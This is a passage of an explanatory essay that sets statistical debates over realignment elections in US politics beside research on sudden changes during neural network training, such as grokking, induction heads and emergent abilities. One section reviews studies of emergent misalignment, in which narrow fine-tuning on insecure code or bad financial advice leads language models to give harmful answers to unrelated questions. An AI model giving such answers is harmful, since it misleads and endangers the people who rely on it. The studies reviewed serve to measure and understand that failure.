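In *Cycles in American National Electoral Politics, 1854–2006*, Merrill, Grofman and Brunell (2008) looked for regular rises and falls instead of breaks. They used spectral analysis, which treats a series as a sum of waves of different lengths and measures how much each wave contributes. If waves of one length contribute far more than the others, the series has a cycle of about that length.

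The strongest cycle was about 26 years for the Democratic share of House seats, 28 for the Senate and 26 for the presidential vote. The House and Senate cycles are statistically significant, but the presidential cycle is not on the same test (p = 0.27), though there are only half as many presidential elections as congressional ones, and individual candidates affect them more.

These figures are for a full cycle, which includes one party's rise and the other's, so each party is ahead for only about 13 years. Burnham's thirty-odd years was the time between one realignment and the next, which is comparable to half a cycle, even though the number is closer to a full one. On this evidence, his interval is more than twice as long as it should be.

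A cycle also differs from a series of breaks. In a smooth wave, support is always rising or falling, and it follows the same rule throughout. If we split the wave where it crosses the middle, the averages on either side differ a lot, as they would after a critical election, even though the rule didn't change at the crossing.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that gradual cycles describe American electoral history better than critical elections do, although they accept that some transitions were abrupt. I think the spectral analysis supports only part of this conclusion. If the parties had switched dominance abruptly every 13 years, with flat support between switches, the strongest wave would still be 26 years long. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence against Burnham's timing than against his claim that the changes were abrupt.

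Merrill and colleagues also built a model that produces gradual cycles. In it, each party is torn between the policies it prefers and those of the median voter, the governing party has an advantage at the next election, and voters slowly move away from whoever governs. After they fitted the model to the returns, its predictions correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with smoothed versions of the three series. This shows that gradual forces could have produced a pattern like the real one. But the length of the cycle depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the governing party's advantage from 0.04 to 0.12 lengthens the cycle from about 13 years to 48, and they say the model cannot forecast exact lengths.

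Merrill and colleagues also weaken one of Mayhew's arguments. Mayhew had cited a test by Daniel Gans, who counted runs (unbroken sequences of wins by one party) in presidential elections and found about as many as coin-tossing would produce. Merrill and colleagues point out that regular cycles could produce the same number. A 24-year cycle has six presidential elections and two changes of party, which gives about 13 runs in 38 elections. If presidents always won a second term, each cycle would in effect have only three contests, and they calculate that 38 contests would then have about 25 runs. The real figure for a cycle is probably between 13 and 25, and coin-tossing gives 19.5, so Gans's test could not have detected a cycle even if there was one. In the House, which has more elections, there were 18 runs, while chance would give 39.

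The best evidence for a cycle may be a set of old forecasts by the historian Arthur Schlesinger Sr., which Merrill and colleagues consider accurate. In 1924 he predicted that the conservatism of the time would last until about 1932. In 1939 he said that the liberal mood would end in about 1947, and in 1949 that the reaction against it would end in 1962 and a new conservative period would begin around 1978. The forecasts are much stronger evidence because Schlesinger gave the dates beforehand. But he was forecasting the country's mood, not which party would win, and it is easier to find signs of a given mood near a predicted year.

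### Patterns among the states

National totals can hide changes in who votes for whom, such as the divergence between groups of towns that Key found in the 1928 vote. *Electoral Continuity and Change, 1868-1996* (Bartels 1998) therefore used the presidential vote in each state, and Mayhew relied heavily on its results. Campbell objected that the study gave every state equal weight and was sensitive to unusual elections such as 1912. Bartels's update, *Trench Warfare*, covers elections from 1880 to 2020 and weights the states by turnout, which deals with the first objection.

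For each election, Bartels predicts every state's margin between the parties from its margins in the three previous elections. The sum of the three coefficients measures continuity. A sum of 1 means the old pattern carried over in full, 0.5 means half of it eroded, and 0 means it vanished. The sum averages about 0.85. Bartels also measures the "shock" of each election by combining the national swing with the typical state's departure from its prediction. In 2020 the swing was 2.17 points and the typical departure was 2.70, so the shock was √(2.17² + 2.70²), or about 3.5 points. That is the smallest shock since at least 1880.

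By this measure, 1896 had little lasting effect. Although the same two candidates, William McKinley and William Jennings Bryan, ran again in 1900, the states' voting pattern that year depended about as much on 1888 (a coefficient of 0.50) as on 1896 (0.47), and Bartels finds that the distinctive pattern of 1896 then disappeared. This does not contradict Campbell's result, because a party that gains about equally everywhere changes the national balance without changing the ranking of the states. Key had found losses of roughly that sort in New England in 1896.

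The state pattern changed most in 1964, when the Democrats' support for civil rights ended an arrangement that had lasted for more than eighty years, though the South's realignment took decades longer. The Democratic vote in 1968 resembled the 1960 vote (coefficient 0.82) much more than the 1964 vote (0.18), partly because the southern segregationist George Wallace ran as a third candidate.

Bartels's results also don't much resemble stable eras separated by brief breaks. In seven of the thirteen elections from 1928 to 1976, at least half of the previous pattern eroded. The calmer periods were from the end of Reconstruction to 1912 and from about 1980 onwards. So the New Deal era, which the theory treats as stable, falls within a half-century of frequent disruption.

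Bartels also offers a simple explanation for why party fortunes rise and fall. In the national vote, a party's expected margin is about 0.54 times its last margin minus 0.50 times the one before. If we ignore new shocks and the regression's constant, a party that wins by 10 points can expect to win the next election by 5.4, then lose the following three by 2.1, 3.8 and 1.0 before winning again. One large victory therefore sets off a fading swing that takes about twenty years, without any realignment or build-up of tension.

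### Testing size and durability together

Key's definition required a change to be both sharp and durable, but most of these methods do not test the two requirements separately. In 2012 Brunell, Grofman and Merrill, who had found the cycles, applied both requirements to congressional elections. This is a good way to state the theory because durability rules out large swings that soon reverse, like New Hampshire's in 1932, and sharpness rules out slow drift, which may last for decades without a large enough change in any single election.

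Which years qualify as realignments depends on whether the analyst first removes the long-term trend from the data. Both methods are reasonable, since raw figures show the change that politicians faced, and detrended figures show how far an election departed from the direction in which support was already moving. But an analyst who tried both and reported only one would have a good deal of freedom to choose which years qualify.

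The year 1932 does not qualify by itself because the Democrats had already made much of their gain in 1930. When Brunell, Grofman and Merrill consider pairs of successive elections, 1858–60 and 1930–32 stand out. This fits the defenders' complaint that critics wrongly expect a realignment to happen in a single election. But if two elections may count as one break, someone could argue for counting three or four.

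### What searching does to significance

Most of the t-statistics above rest on the assumption that the analyst chose the date without looking at the results. The standard test for a known date is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. We fit one model to the whole series and add up its squared errors. Then we fit the model separately before and after the date and add up the squared errors again. If the second total is much smaller, the separate models fit the data better than chance would explain. The manual page for *estat sbknown*, a command in the statistics program Stata, shows an equivalent version, which adds a set of terms that switch on at the break and tests whether their coefficients are all zero.

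For the ten elections in the earlier example, the squared errors add up to 82.5 with a single average and 20 with two. Dividing the reduction of 62.5 by the leftover error per spare observation (20/8 = 2.5) gives 25, the square of the t-statistic. In a long series with one changing average, the 5 per cent critical value is about 3.8, so 25 is easily significant. Like the t-test, this version would give the same result for the steady climb. An analyst who suspects a trend should fit a line, rather than an average, to each half.

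The critical value of 3.8 is valid only for a test at one date chosen in advance. Twenty independent tests at the 5 per cent level would have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, though the true rate is lower because tests at neighbouring dates use almost the same data. Campbell considered 27 of his 35 presidential elections as possible realignments.

The Quandt–Andrews test allows for the search. We calculate the Chow statistic at every date in the middle of the series, usually leaving out the first and last 15 per cent, and keep the largest. We then compare it with a higher critical value, which takes into account that we picked the best of many. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these values at the 5 per cent level:

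| Quantities that may change | One date, no search | Search over the middle 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One, such as an average | 3.79 | 8.68 |
| Two, such as a level and a slope | 5.97 | 11.72 |

Andrews obtained the values by simulation, which is why the first is 3.79 rather than the textbook 3.84. The 10 per cent value for the one-quantity search is 7.12, so anyone who searched that widely but used 3.8 would get false alarms well over 10 per cent of the time.

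We can apply the higher value, 8.68, to Campbell's presidential results, but only approximately, because Andrews's values are for a single break in a long series and Campbell was estimating three breaks in a short one. Without 1912, his t-statistics for 1896 and 1968 are 2.18 and 2.21. Their squares, 4.8 and 4.9, are above 3.8 but well below 8.68. Campbell reports only that the 1932 shift is significant at the 1 per cent level, but his other figures imply a t-statistic of about 3.8, whose square is over 14, so 1932 passes even if we treat the date as unknown. With 1912 included, however, the square for 1932 drops to about 7, which would not pass.

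The date 1896 was not independent of the voting data, because the scholars who identified it had already seen how people voted. This is true even if Campbell took the date from them instead of searching for it. For a statistical test, a date counts as known only if it comes from a source other than the votes, such as a change in the law, or if someone announced it before the votes came in.

Even the higher values can be too lenient when data are scarce. In his lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests for a break in a model of American economic growth with about 200 quarterly observations. The standard method gives p = 0.008, which looks like strong evidence of a break. He then simulates series without a break and finds that p is really about 0.106, which is not significant. The election studies use much shorter series, of 35 to 77 elections.

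The date of a break can also be much less certain than its existence. Hansen finds clear evidence that economic growth became steadier in the 1980s, and his best estimate of the date is 1983. One method gives a 90 per cent interval of about six months around that date, while another gives an interval from late 1980 to late 1993. If the date of a strong break can be this uncertain with quarterly data, elections held every four years are unlikely to settle whether a realignment began in 1896 or 1900.

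### Which dates survive

The studies define a break differently and cover different years, so agreement between them is more informative than any single result. The table also includes Rhodes's 2017 dissertation, *An Evaluation of Critical Realignment Theory*, which compared successive eras using both classical and Bayesian regression and found similar results with each.

| Study | What it looks for | Returns used | Dates |
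|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | Change in the average across a sliding window | President | 1854 and 1874 singled out |
| Campbell | Different averages in neighbouring eras | President and House, 1868–2004 | 1874 (House), 1894–96, 1930–32, 1968 (president), 1994 (House) |
| Jones and colleagues | Switches between hidden regimes | House, 1854–2002; Senate, 1914–2000 | 1874, 1894, 1930, perhaps 1994 |
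| Merrill and colleagues | Regular cycles | President, House and Senate, 1854–2006 | No breaks; cycles of 25 to 28 years |
| Brunell, Grofman and Merrill | Changes both large and lasting | Congress | 1858–60 and 1930–32, as pairs |
| Bartels | Loss of the previous pattern among states | President, 1880–2020 | 1964 most clearly; frequent disruption from 1928 to 1976 |
| Rhodes | Differences between successive eras | President and Congress | 1860 and 1932; also 1996 for Congress |

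The early 1930s have the best support as the date of a realignment. The change appears in the presidential vote, the House and the Senate, and it holds up under most reasonable choices of method if we treat 1930 and 1932 as one transition. The years around 1860 are also well supported in the studies that go back far enough, although the House series that Jones and colleagues used begins in 1854 and so contains very few elections before the break.

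The evidence for a realignment in 1894–96 is fairly good for the House, but for the presidency it depends on leaving out 1912, and for the pattern among the states it is poor. Rhodes did not find a realignment in those years. The evidence for 1874 comes mainly from congressional elections and is hard to separate from the South's return to normal politics. Campbell's data also include only three House elections before 1874.

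The 1994 date has the opposite problem, because Campbell had only six House elections from the new era. The usual 15 per cent rule would exclude the first and last ten of his 69 elections from the search, so a Quandt–Andrews test on his series would not have considered either 1874 or 1994. Later elections have made a lasting change in the House more believable, but statistics could not have established it in 2003 or 2006.

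None of the dates in the table is earlier than 1854, so these searches do not support the first two dates on the canonical calendar, 1800 and 1828. That leaves at most three canonical dates, with only two intervals between them, for testing a cycle of about thirty years.

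## Phase changes during the training of a model

Claims about the training of an AI model are much easier to test than claims about the election of 1896, which nobody can rerun. If the model is small, a researcher can train it hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. The aim is to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. A random seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the starting weights, so comparing runs that differ only in their seed shows how much of a result is due to chance.

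### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to answer unseen ones correctly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delay and gave it its name. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on part of a table of results for an operation such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and tested it on the rest. Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half, and improved very little there before step 100,000.

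How sudden the improvement looks depends on whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. It may have taken up nine-tenths of the run, but it looks much quicker on a logarithmic axis. The long delay is clear on either.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) explains what happens during the delay. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs, then reverse-engineered the finished network. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2, and adding hours means adding angles. The network learned to do this on a clock with 113 hours. It represents the numbers *a* and *b* as angles, combines them with trigonometric identities, and scores each possible answer *c* by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. A single wave gives some wrong answers nearly as high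 a score, so the network adds waves at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which reinforce one another at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while deleting everything else cut its loss by 70 per cent. They then used the same deletions to study the training run. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the clock method improves. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training examples without those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memory.

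| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network had therefore built its clock method before its answers to unseen pairs improved. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay (a training setting that keeps pulling weights towards zero) removed the memorized solution.

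This resembles Burnham's account of realignment, in which pressure builds up for years before anything visible happens. Unlike that pressure, restricted and excluded loss have exact definitions, and anyone can calculate them. But they depend on hindsight, because nobody knows which five frequencies to keep until training has finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Not all the internal changes were gradual, since the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies quite sharply during cleanup.

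### Moving and predicting the date

If competition between memorizing and calculating explains grokking, then changing the data or the weight decay should change when grokking happens, and experiments show that it does. Power and colleagues found that, for one task, removing 1 per cent of the training data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. If each further cut had the same effect, five cuts would make the wait five to eight times as long. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and that grokking never happened without weight decay or some similar restraint. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it usually appears.

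In 2023 Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when the jump would happen. By 2026 researchers could do so roughly. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula to the time that networks take to grok under different settings, then tests it on settings left out of the fit. The typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and one in ten is wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on which setting was left out. Repeating a run with another seed usually changes the time by only about 8 per cent, so most of the error comes from the formula rather than chance. A forecast of 10,000 steps that might mean 6,700 or 15,000 is still imprecise, but it can be tested, unlike a forecast that change will come "once enough tension has built up".

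Luck matters much more near the boundary between success and failure. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a network of only 11,856 weights on modular arithmetic, using 300 seeds, and compared runs on one processor thread with runs on four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding errors, but changing it reversed the outcome for 49 seeds. The overall success rate hardly changed, with 74 runs grokking on one thread and 81 on four. Weight decay, by contrast, had a large effect on the rate. With ten seeds at each setting, 20 per cent of runs grokked with no decay, 90 per cent with a moderate amount and none with a large amount.

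Ootani nearly drew the wrong conclusion several times. At first, running the network on a graphics processor seemed to cut the success rate from 95 per cent to 45. But over 100 paired seeds, the rates were 86 per cent on the ordinary processor and 85 on the graphics processor. Political scientists cannot rerun American history to make this check, so a similar false pattern could survive in their data indefinitely.

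Key required a critical election to produce a change that was both sharp and durable, but the change produced by grokking does not always last. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize gets worse again as training continues. The timing of the decline varies between seeds, but it always follows successful grokking.

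### When a jump is a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The term has a stricter meaning in physics. Because the change in any finite system is somewhat gradual, physicists measure an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the two phases, in systems of increasing size. The change is a phase transition if it keeps getting sharper as the system grows, and a smooth crossover if it doesn't.

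Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to modular addition, treating the modulus as the system's size. Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is in a few directions, which they expect when the network has found a structured solution. They trained 50 seeds for each of 130 combinations of modulus and share of the addition table used for training, 6,500 runs in total, and then searched more finely near the boundary.

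The change sharpened as the modulus grew, and the curves for different moduli crossed near the same point, where the training data contained about 40 per cent of the table. Differences between seeds also peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with the modulus, as it should in a true transition. Bi and colleagues listed results that would have refuted their claim, such as crossings that drifted steadily with size. They could not establish the type of transition, and they compared it with only one simple model of a smooth crossover.

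In this test, Bi and colleagues varied the amount of training data and measured the networks late in training, so the sharp boundary they found is between networks that end up with different solutions. This is good evidence for a phase transition, but it does not show that any one network changes abruptly during training.

### Induction heads

Language models go through a sudden change early in training. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can predict "sat on the mat" by finding the earlier "The cat" and copying what came next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied the components that do this, called induction heads, in 34 transformers. They suspected that these components account for most in-context learning, the ability to predict better by using earlier parts of a text.

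"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was less than 0.15 after roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, grew to about 0.4 by roughly 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

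Olsson and colleagues chose the boundaries of this window from the in-context learning curve, so the curve's sharp rise inside the window is not independent evidence. The other two changes are independent evidence, because the choice did not guarantee that they would happen at the same time. Similarly, in Key's towns, only the persistence of the gap counted as evidence.

Olsson and colleagues also changed when in-context learning appeared during training. An induction head normally needs two layers, one to record which token came before and one to search for a match. They altered the architecture so that a single layer could do both. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they had otherwise lacked, and larger models acquired it earlier. They consider their strongest evidence to be a different experiment, in which removing the induction heads from small trained models also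 removed much of the ability. They did not do this for the largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational, and with about 15 checkpoints per run it was hard to tell whether two changes coincided.

Later work makes the timing more predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length should roughly quadruple the time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a law to predict the timing in language models and repeats six of its configurations with three seeds each.

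### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a general reason why learning might happen in stages. It applies to models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights do equally well. The local learning coefficient, written λ, is lower when the weights near a solution can change more freely without raising the loss.

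Suppose a network has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss below some small ε form a disc of area πε, which is proportional to ε¹. If the loss is just x², *y* can vary freely, and those settings form a strip whose area is proportional to ε^½. The exponent, λ, is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A solution with a lower λ is simpler and easier to find.

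The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After *n* examples, it favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where *L* is the average loss and *λ* measures complexity. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.5 and a *λ* of 10, and a better but more complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a *λ* of 20. With few examples, the learner favours the crude solution because complexity matters more. The two have equal free energy at about 650 examples. If we ignore the smaller terms, the odds are about 50 to 1 in favour of the crude solution at 600 examples and about 90 to 1 in favour of the better one at 700. The theory calls this switch a phase transition.

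Both free energies in this example change smoothly, yet the learner switches solutions quickly. This helps with the question of whether grokking is a discontinuity. In Nanda and colleagues' network, performance on unseen pairs stayed poor for thousands of epochs and then made a level jump. The network's method also changed in kind, from memory to calculation, but gradually. Whether grokking counts as sudden therefore depends on which of these is measured. Anyone who knows what to measure inside the network could see the change coming, but someone who sees only its answers should expect a jump.

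It is less clear that the theory describes real training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that researchers have verified it for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to ordinary training remains a conjecture. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a link in a language model with about 3 million weights. The researchers estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages. In the first, the model learned which word tends to follow which. In the second it learned common phrases, and in the third and fourth it formed induction heads.

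An analyst could get more or fewer stages by changing the smoothing or the definition of "level". But Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries from one quantity and then checked them against others, and similar stages appeared with other seeds. However, they found no significant change in the fifth stage, and λ fell during the third, whereas the standard transition in the theory raises it. They also say they have not shown that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour.

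### Emergent misalignment

A similar claim about harmful behaviour matters more for safety than the claims above about useful abilities. Emergent misalignment happens when developers train a language model further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Edward Turner and coauthors reported that this involved a sharp transition inside the model.

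Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the result by training Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on bad financial advice. The model became misaligned, but they found no consistent transition. They looked for one by tracking the direction in which the newly trained weights were moving, since an abrupt turn would suggest a switch to a different solution. They saw a turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur when they repeated the bad training later in the run.

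The researchers also found that training on good advice seemed to remove the misalignment within 40 examples, and that further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again, so the difference in length had produced what looked like a sudden and lasting change.

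Other evidence points to a more gradual process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most cases misalignment increases steadily as the logarithm of the training loss falls. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, in training runs of 40 steps. By the time misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the intended task, so stopping early would often have avoided it. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another, so a single run would have made the timing seem more exact than it was.

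There is fairly good evidence for emergent misalignment, but only weak evidence that it arises through a phase transition. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if another model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100, and such a cutoff can make a steady decline in scores look abrupt.

### Larger models

Several studies have looked for stages in the training of larger language models and generally found them. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the predictions of models trained from different seeds and identifies four phases. After a uniform start, the models quickly become more alike, then quickly diverge. Only the larger of these models then slowly converge again. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds three phases in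 the way models represent text internally.

These counts do not contradict each other, because the studies measure different things. Caughey suggested that historians give taxation and immigration policy their own periods, and it makes sense to do the same for each quantity measured during training. The claim that "the model entered a new phase" therefore conveys little unless it specifies the quantity.

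An average can also hide abrupt changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies models of 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. Overall loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities appear sharply when the model learns the attention pattern that a task needs, and the timing varies with the seed. This claim is more specific than "training is discontinuous", and better, because it includes a mechanism that researchers can look for.

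Equally good tests are hard to run on the biggest models. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) looks for phases in models of up to 32 billion weights using 26 checkpoints from each, many of them early in training. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses ten evenly spaced checkpoints. With so few, a change that takes a tenth of the run can look instantaneous. Ootani leaves open whether tiny rounding errors would still decide the outcome in a large model, where their effects might average out. Developers could settle part of this by saving more checkpoints, but repeating a frontier training run even ten times would be extremely expensive. Researchers studying the most capable models are therefore closer to the position of the political scientists, with one history to study and few measurements of it.

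## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers have also reported abrupt changes when they compare finished models of different sizes. As developers use more weights, data and computing power ("compute"), a language model's loss usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law, but its scores on particular tasks may improve less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

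On one set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA until it had 68 billion. Another test checks whether a model can identify a word's meaning in context. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later scored above chance with 540 billion.

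The definition combines two claims, that the change is sharp and that it is unpredictable. One can be true without the other. Water, for example, freezes abruptly, but at a temperature we can predict.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and it earns credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰:

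| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50 to 80 per cent adds about 11 points to the final score, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent, half as large an increase, adds 49. If we plotted only the final score, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

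Small tests make gradual improvement look even more sudden. If a problem requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right half the time has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 such problems, so it appears unable to do the task. On 10,000 problems, it would solve about ten.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and Schaeffer and his coauthors admit they are not. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the model would get the whole answer right with probability *p*, and the scoring would cause no distortion. But the approximation worked fairly well for GPT-3's arithmetic, where accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became smooth. With larger tests, even the smallest models did better than chance. Schaeffer and his coauthors had only four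 sizes of GPT-3 to compare, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so almost any improvement between those two would have looked abrupt.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of the claimed cases used one of two metrics, out of 39 in the collection. One gives credit only for an answer that matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. This suggests that the choice of metric produces the apparent jumps, but the evidence would be stronger if we knew how often BIG-Bench used those two metrics overall. If most tasks used them, most apparent jumps would involve them whatever the cause. A second test avoids this problem. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly, the jumps disappeared when they rescored the results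 with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

The other 8 per cent of cases rest on other metrics, some of which are also harsh, so these cases should not be treated as proven.

Schaeffer and colleagues then produced apparent emergence on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. One group of networks compressed and reconstructed pictures, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, some cutoffs made the ability seem to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but not that one did so in any particular language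 model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that analysts have many results to choose from. By its figures, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, which gives some 88,000 combinations. A few of these would probably show a sharp rise by chance.

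Elections also have an all-or-nothing score, so relatively small gains in votes could turn whole regions into Republican strongholds in the House elections that Brady studied. An analyst who counts seats may therefore find a critical election when the vote totals show an ordinary swing. Votes better measure how far opinion has moved, but seats decide which party controls the House.

### Thresholds that remain

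Some tasks are all or nothing in the same way. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the metric that matters for policy may itself be discontinuous. If a dangerous task has ten steps, we care mainly about whether a model can complete all ten. Even so, the model's underlying skill may improve smoothly, and someone who measured success on each step could predict the jump. Their reply therefore supports the claim that emergent abilities are sharp better than the claim that they are unpredictable.

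Other evidence challenges the critique more directly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them on twelve sets of tasks throughout training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues used a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Snell and colleagues found the same with a similar metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday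 reasoning.

The Brier score improved before the threshold, but that is weak evidence of growing ability. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75 without reading the question, and a confidently wrong model scores worse. The score can therefore improve towards 0.75 just because the model has become less confident. This might also explain some of LaMDA's smooth progress.

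Du and colleagues found a change in slope rather than a jump in level, since scores climb gradually after the threshold. The change depends on a model's loss rather than its size, and a smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more data. The threshold loss of 2.2 has no general significance because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

### Two groups of models

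Most studies of emergence train one model at each size. Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs at one size learn a task perfectly and the rest learn nothing, and that at the next size 60 per cent learn it. With one run at each size, a researcher has a 48 per cent chance of seeing the score rise from 0 to 100 and an 8 per cent chance of seeing it fall from 100 to 0. The average score over many runs would rise only from 20 to 60.

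Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on longer ones. They trained models of each size with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with size. With some seeds the ability seemed to emerge suddenly as the models grew, while with others it improved smoothly.

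The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss, so harsh scoring can't be the whole explanation. The distribution itself also changed abruptly at one point, when a group of successful runs appeared at a certain minimum size below which no run succeeded. A typical run began to succeed only at a larger size, so a single run per size would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

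The evidence from real language models is more limited. Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train many from scratch, so they reset the last layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained them further with 80 seeds. With 10 per cent of exam questions in the training data, the runs with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups on MMLU, while all the runs with 1.5 billion did about as well as chance or better. The two groups differed mostly in whether the model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

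In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, researchers copied attention patterns from a model that had just acquired an ability into a checkpoint from shortly before, and this recovered most of the improvement. That is good evidence that the ability came from a change of kind inside the model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that emergence should mean this sort of internal reorganization, which allows a new and simpler description of the system, and not just a jump in a score.

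### Predicting a jump from smaller models

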